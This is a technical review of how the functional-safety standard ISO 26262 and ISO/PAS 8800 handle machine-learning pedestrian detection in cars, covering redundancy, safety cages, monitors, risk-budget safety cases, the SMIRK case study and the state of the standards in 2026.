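*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much detectors' errors overlap. Suppose two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both detect the person, one detects the bicycle and neither detects the dog. The share of objects that at least one detector gets right, here 2/3, is the most that any voting rule can achieve, because no rule can recover an error that all the detectors make. The share that all of them get right, here 1/3, is the least that a rule can achieve. The choice of rule also shifts risk between hazards. A car that accepts any single detection misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for every detector's false alarms. Nagao and Machida tested their measures in a driving simulator, where they used them to choose detectors with complementary errors.

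Experiments with other software give reason for caution about assuming that failures are independent. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Nogueira and colleagues found the same for programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

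Programs that fail in different ways can also share a fault. For one problem in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most of the failures came from the same flawed approach. Buying models from different companies may not help much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than chance.

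None of these experiments concerned pedestrian detection, so their numbers do not carry over to cars. But the experiments do support the advice in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) that developers should not assume that failures are independent and should, where possible, base their estimates on measured correlations between them.

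### Safety envelopes and fallbacks

A safety envelope, also called a safety cage, separates the safety requirement from the rest of the function. In the 2018 version, developers first strengthen the requirement until they can specify it completely, for example by requiring the car to avoid all obstacles instead of just pedestrians. They then program a component to meet that requirement and run it beside the trained model. Only the programmed component provides the safety-critical function, and the model can make the driving smoother or more efficient within the limits that component sets. In the 2017 paper's variant, the model can select only from behaviours already known to be safe.

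Salay and Czarnecki aim for a zero error rate, which is achievable only if the programmed component can find every obstacle. But programmed perception makes errors too, as the emergency-brake radar that mistook a coke can for a car shows. An obstacle detector also cannot anticipate that a person on the pavement, unlike a litter bin, may step into the road. BMW's design similarly separates a comfort channel, which normally drives, from three simple safety checks that can override it. But in the published example the checks get their information from neural networks, one for each sensor, so the envelope still depends on trained perception.

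The simplex architecture uses the trained model by default and a conservative rule as a fallback:

1. The model classifies an object and reports how confident it is.
2. If its confidence is high, the car uses the answer.
3. If its confidence is low, the car applies a simple rule that anything under 8 feet tall is a pedestrian.

Applying the fallback to every object would be impractical, since the car would treat every hydrant as a person. Applying it only to objects the model is unsure about means the car misses fewer pedestrians but drives more cautiously. The fallback doesn't help when the model is confident but wrong. Salay and Czarnecki also note that distance from the model's decision boundary, a common measure of confidence, is less reliable for rare inputs.

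The height rule can also check only objects that the system has detected, and this limitation matters more for the missed-pedestrian hazard. The 2017 paper uses the rule to filter out false positives, with a maximum height of 9 feet, so the car can ignore a reported pedestrian who is 12 feet tall. But if no part of the system has detected the child behind a parked car, there is no height to check.

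### Dividing an ASIL between a model and a monitor

ASIL decomposition appears to offer a way around these difficulties, because it would let the trained model have a lower ASIL than the function it serves. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares five ways of reconciling machine learning with functional-safety standards. It gives each a rough score from 0 to 3 for development work, hardware cost, difficulty and work after retraining, and adds the four scores. A lower total is better.

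| Concept | Total | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety monitor | 7 | repeat the integration test |
| Three or more redundant models | 11 | test the components and their integration |
| Assessment of the development process, with explainable AI | 7 | reassess the process |
| Measured rate of dangerous failures | 5 | measure again |
| Proven in use | 5 | not allowed |

The scores estimate the concepts' cost and effort, not their safety. Morikawa and Matsubara consider the monitor the most applicable in practice. It watches the trained model and, when it detects danger, stops the model or substitutes a safe output. The model can then be developed at QM if the monitor is sufficiently independent and carries the full original ASIL. Formally, this is the split of ASIL D into D and QM that ISO 26262 permits.

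The BMW framework gives a lane-keeping example in which a similar division works. The driver cannot control a sudden, violent steering movement, so it requires an ASIL D safeguard. Engineers can build one by limiting the steering force, which requires no complex perception. The driver can correct the smaller errors that remain, so these usually fall under QM. At Level 3 and above, the division no longer works, because there is little or no driver fallback and the perception system must meet the demanding requirements itself. Likewise, a monitor that guards against missed pedestrians must detect pedestrians or obstacles on its own. If the monitor carries ASIL D, the developer faces the original problem again, unless a simpler obstacle detector is good enough.

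Redundant models do not solve the problem either, because each would have to meet the original safety requirement alone. The BMW framework concludes that its three sensor channels cannot do this, because the performance of each is somewhat uncertain. The requirement in its example is rated ASIL B, so each channel keeps that rating despite the redundancy. Morikawa and Matsubara suggest treating simultaneous errors by three or more models like multiple independent hardware faults, for which the standard requires no safety measures. But they add that each model may still need measures against systematic faults at the original ASIL, and the comparison with hardware does not hold if the models share errors.

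Their concept of a measured failure rate, borrowed from a specification for industrial safety sensors, addresses the missing number directly. The probability P of a safe output must satisfy

P > 1 − L/D

where L is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and D is how often per hour the system calls on the function. With L = 10<sup>-7</sup> and D = 4, at most 2.5 in 100 million outputs may be unsafe. Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate the method with a distance measurement whose errors follow a normal distribution. At such low probabilities the result depends on the far tails of the curve, where a developer is likely to have little or no data.

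In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built and tested a monitor called FAME. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language for describing how signals change over time, and a tool turns the rule into monitoring software. They ran a camera-based detector through 100 ordinary simulated scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The rule required the detector's confidence score for any object it classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

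The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 79% to 99%. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios, from which Yang and Wang calculate a false-alarm rate of at most 3.6%. A rate of 3.6% would be far too high for a device that can trigger an emergency stop, so the test is too small to show whether the monitor's false-alarm rate is acceptable. Yang and Wang also defined failure by the same rule that the monitor enforces, so the test does not show how many other dangerous errors the monitor would catch.

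In both missed cases, the detector confidently classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a real pedestrian must not be classified as a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, where the true class is known, but a monitor on the road would need another way to recognize the pedestrian.

Yang and Wang present FAME as an example of ASIL decomposition, in which a model responsible for an ASIL D function works with a monitor verified to, for example, ASIL B. Under the permitted splits, the trained model would then still have to meet ASIL B, which leaves most of the conflicts over specification and verification unresolved. The model could be rated QM only if the monitor met ASIL D. FAME monitors the detector's own output, so it can flag a known pedestrian's disappearance in glare, but it has no independent means of finding a pedestrian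 the detector never detected. Decomposition requires each element to meet the original requirement alone, which FAME therefore cannot do. It may still be valuable as an additional safety mechanism.

In *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026) try to build the redundancy into a single large transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Separate encoders convert each sensor's data into a shared numerical representation, which later stages use to interpret the scene. If the camera fails, the lidar encoder should still supply enough information for the car to continue with reduced performance. Kirchner and colleagues compare the encoders to redundant subsystems under ASIL decomposition, and the fusion stage to a voter.

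A conventional voter is simple enough to develop by the ordinary rules. In the BMW example, the voter is checked with static analysis and full branch coverage at ASIL B. A transformer's fusion stage, by contrast, is itself a trained network, and an error there can affect the information from every sensor. The proposed implementation joins the paths even earlier, by projecting the lidar data onto the camera image and feeding the merged data into one vision transformer. A fault in that transformer, or in the alignment of the two sensors, could disable both paths. Kirchner and colleagues present the design as a concept, without measurements, and leave verifying the paths' independence to future work. Under the decomposition rules, the whole network keeps the ASIL of the function it serves until someone verifies that independence.

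## Amend the standard or write another: the debate from 2019 to 2026

Salay and Czarnecki assumed that ISO could keep Part 6 and change the requirements that machine learning breaks. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, also looked for ways to adapt the standard, and reported three adaptations as critical for developing machine learning in compliance with it. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, published in a journal in 2019, Borg, Englund and their colleagues were more pessimistic. They did not believe in any quick fix for ISO 26262 and thought that new standards would probably have to bridge the gap.

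### The evidence for new standards

A safety standard collects practices that engineers already trust, so it tends to lag behind research. ISO wrote ISO 26262 long before deep networks in cars were an issue. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with industry partners and found that nobody could answer basic questions, such as whether a neural network is a software unit or a component, what complete test coverage of one would mean, and whether developers could treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the standard's numerical targets for hardware.

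Borg and colleagues also reviewed 64 papers on verifying machine learning in safety-critical systems. Of these, 29 dated from 2002 to 2007 and mostly concerned neural networks in flight controllers, so they advised carmakers to learn from aerospace. None of the solutions in the papers addressed how to specify requirements, which is where the conflict with ISO 26262 begins.

In the summer of 2017 the researchers surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of whom worked in automotive and 14 in aerospace. Of the 49, 29 (59%) said that their organisation regarded verifying machine learning as particularly challenging, and 10 (20%) thought their organisation was well prepared. The percentages may not hold for the industry because this was a convenience sample, recruited from the researchers' own contacts and through advertisements in LinkedIn groups. The researchers did not ask respondents whether ISO should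 amend the standard or write another. The results therefore support the claim that there was a problem, but the preference for new standards was the researchers' own judgement.

### From method tables to safety cases

A method table has to name suitable methods before a project begins, but there was little agreement on which methods suited machine learning. Researchers therefore put more weight on the safety case. ISO 26262 already requires one, but under Part 6 much of the evidence is that developers applied the recommended methods. In the newer work, developers start from a claim about safety, divide it into smaller claims and give evidence for each, using any method that supports the claim. This makes the assessor's job harder, because the assessor must judge whether the whole argument holds without a list of methods to check it against.

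The developers also need something to test the model against. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), an analysis from the Japanese supplier DENSO, found that trained models lack a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness. It proposed using the test data as the requirements specification and the training data as the design specification. Developers commonly split one pool of data into these two sets, so the test data reflect whatever they happened to collect. Under the proposal, the customer and the developer would agree on the test data first.

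In their example, 40% of the test data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The model must recognise 90% of pedestrians by day and 85% at night, when vehicles have higher priority. Such targets would give testers a pass mark that allows for some errors, which Part 6 lacks. The percentages are only illustrative, and a developer would still have to work out what figure is safe enough.

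### From a crash rate to an error rate

The three DENSO researchers took up that problem with Salay, Czarnecki and others in *The missing link* (2021). Salay and colleagues wrote a template for the part of a safety case that connects the safety of the whole car to the performance of its perception component. The argument has five steps:

1. Set a maximum probability for crashes that the component's errors cause, assuming that the rest of the car works as designed.
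2. Divide this "risk budget" between the dangerous situations found in the hazard analysis, and keep a remainder for those the analysis missed.
3. For each situation, estimate how often it arises, how often the dangerous errors then occur and how often they cause a crash.
4. Divide the error estimate between conditions that affect perception, such as rain or crowded scenes.
5. Work out what error rate in single frames would keep the sequences rare enough, and test the component against it.

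In symbols, the first three steps require

r + Σ e<sub>i</sub> · m<sub>i</sub> · c<sub>i</sub> ≤ γ

where γ is the budget, r is the remainder, and e<sub>i</sub>, m<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>i</sub> are upper bounds on the three estimates for situation *i*. The division into claims depends on the perception task and not on the particular model. After retraining, developers can therefore keep the argument and the test sets, and recalculate the error rates.

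Salay and colleagues tried the template on a lidar-based detector approaching a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. The detector processes ten frames a second, and the tracking software drops a car only after nine consecutive misses. They calculated from physics and simulation that interrupting braking for about half a second, or five frames, could cause a crash. The detector would therefore have to miss the car in at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 during the approach. They tested the detector on recordings made in Karlsruhe, Germany, in clear summer daylight.

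| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (99% confidence) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on the probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2.06 × 10<sup>-3</sup> |

The probability of a dangerous sequence, weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are, is at most about 10<sup>-4</sup> per approach. Salay and colleagues assumed one approach every 500 metres and a crash after every dangerous sequence, which gives an upper bound of 2.2 × 10<sup>-7</sup> crashes per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is about one crash in 126 hours of driving. Both assumptions are deliberately cautious, so the true rate could be much lower, but a developer could not use this bound to argue for a high ASIL.

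Crowded scenes account for nearly 90% of the bound because the small sample of 67 frames leaves a lot of uncertainty, even though the observed miss rate was slightly lower in those scenes. More test data could therefore lower the bound without any change to the detector.

The calculation also treats misses as independent, which Salay and colleagues accept is wrong for unusual cars, and this error could instead make the bound on the probability of a dangerous sequence too low. If misses in uncrowded scenes always occurred together, the bound would rise from about 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 15. The case study covers only one situation and leaves the remainder r open, so it shows how to make the argument but does not establish that the detector is safe.

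### The SMIRK safety case

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the machine-learning component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and is meant for country roads with a single pedestrian or object in view. A radar finds objects in the car's path. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

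A second network acts as a safety cage. It learned to compress and reconstruct images like those in the training data, and SMIRK rejects a detection if the reconstruction is poor. Unlike Salay and Czarnecki's safety envelope, which was programmed, the cage is itself a trained model.

The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning, which calls for 34 pieces of documentation and evidence. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images. Three of the requirements show what the cage did:

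| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |

The detector alone produced too many false positives. The cage corrected this but also rejected real pedestrians, which raised the share of missed pedestrians about 18-fold. SMIRK still passed because the limit for misses was generous. Borg and colleagues adapted their performance requirements from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. Under the 2021 template, developers would instead derive such limits from a permitted crash probability, and might not have been able to accept this trade-off.

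The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all of them, but the car still hit two pedestrians, who had started only 15 and 20 metres away. In one of these collisions, the car had barely slowed from 16 metres per second. The team also ran 13 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, and SMIRK never braked for them.

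Borg and colleagues say they have sufficient evidence to show that the machine learning in SMIRK is safe under the narrow conditions it was designed for. They make no claim about its safety on a road and warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what someone has put there, so the system has been exposed to very few of the things that a detector might mistake for a person. They also report that industry partners were highly reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, even for a simulated car.

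### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is a separate document that extends the existing standards. It adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions of an AI system, and extends ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, to cover performance limits, which ISO calls functional insufficiencies. ISO can produce a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.

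Developers first have to decide which parts of a system ISO 26262 can still cover as it stands. An AI system may contain trained models as well as the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. In a system that uses a neural network to estimate how much charge is left in a car's battery, ordinary code that scales the voltage and current readings can stay under ISO 26262, while the trained network needs the new guidance. ISO 21448 is unnecessary here because the system has no complex sensors and does not have to understand its surroundings. ISO gives the similar example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance. A pedestrian detector would need all three documents, but ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient by itself for some simple AI technologies.

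The safety lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with safety requirements that engineers have assigned to the AI system. Developers refine them by defining the range of inputs, restricting dangerous errors in the output, and choosing metrics and thresholds. Datasets have their own lifecycle, which covers safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer collects field data, periodically re-evaluates the safety argument and, where necessary, retrains, revalidates and reapproves the model.

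Several of these provisions correspond to what Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki recommended in 2017:

| 2017 recommendation | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of a hazard | Hazard analysis is out of scope; there is guidance on safe operation and preventing misuse |
| Require tools for detecting machine-learning faults | A model of AI errors and their causes, and a clause on safety analysis |
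| Accept partial specifications and specify the data | Refined safety requirements for supervised learning, and requirements for datasets |
| Do not encourage end-to-end learning | No restriction to particular AI methods; an annex on identifying software units in systems with neural networks |
| State the intent of methods, not their details | Principles for a project-specific safety argument, with examples of measures in an annex |

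The overlap does not prove that the 2017 paper influenced the committee, since both addressed the same gaps. An annex contains ISO's own analysis of where ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning. The clearest difference is over end-to-end learning.

### What it leaves to developers

ISO/PAS 8800 has no equivalent of the Part 6 tables. ISO explains that AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, has to apply the document. In *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025), it complains that, as a result, the document does not define how an AI system should achieve an ASIL. A developer whose pedestrian detector inherits ASIL D still has to decide how much evidence is enough and persuade an assessor.

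CARIAD specialists Emil Gracić and Gregor Pawelke have proposed filling the gap by adding three phases to the lifecycle, for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. They define properties such as robustness and interpretability for the output of each phase. Developers test for these properties, and the more effective their test methods are, the higher the ASIL they can reach. The idea comes from IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262, which assigns a level of rigour to test methods. CARIAD reports that teams at Volkswagen already use the concept. The proposal would bring back something like the method tables, and somebody would have to show that a test rated for ASIL D finds more dangerous faults than one rated for ASIL B.

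The document also leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other standards, so someone must already have turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a requirement on the AI system. This step is difficult for perception, and Salay and colleagues tried to formalise it in 2021. If the permitted error rate is wrong, a developer could follow the rest of the lifecycle correctly and still build an unsafe car.

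*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that AI components rated QM can still contribute to SOTIF hazards. Its example is perception in a driver-assistance system. A developer who uses ASIL decomposition to rate a trained model QM would therefore still have to examine what happens when the model works as designed but fails to recognise a pedestrian.

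The document covers newer kinds of AI less thoroughly. It concentrates on machine learning, but ISO says it does not cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. It has a section on deriving safety requirements for supervised learning but none devoted to language models. A carmaker that wanted a language model to interpret a traffic scene would have to adapt the general principles itself. Defining the range of inputs and the dangerous errors would be much harder than for a detector with a fixed list of object classes.

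Few companies seem to have organised their work around ISO/PAS 8800 so far. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) analysed twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some interviewees knew the document well, but their organisations largely lacked formal arrangements for conforming to it. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is across the industry.

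### The standards in 2026

ISO is now pursuing both options, a new edition of ISO 26262 and a full standard for AI. The certification company UL Solutions predicted in *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would adapt the application of Part 6 to machine learning, much as Salay and Czarnecki had proposed. The company did not expect publication before 2027. Work on the new Part 7 began in October 2024, according to *Road vehicles*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN. By March 2026, the vocabulary in Part 1 and the guidelines in Part 10 had both reached a second working draft, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2026). A working draft is an early stage, and national standards bodies still have to comment and vote on later drafts.

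ISO/PAS 8800 remains in force, but by mid-2026 ISO had marked it "to be revised". The planned successor is a series of International Standards, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026). Part 2 would set general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts would add more detailed ones for particular methods such as machine learning. Those later parts could supply the ASIL-specific rules that CARIAD found missing, although the published scope of Part 2 does not mention ASILs. In March 2026, Part 2 was still at the first stage of ISO's process, when ISO receives a proposal for a new project.
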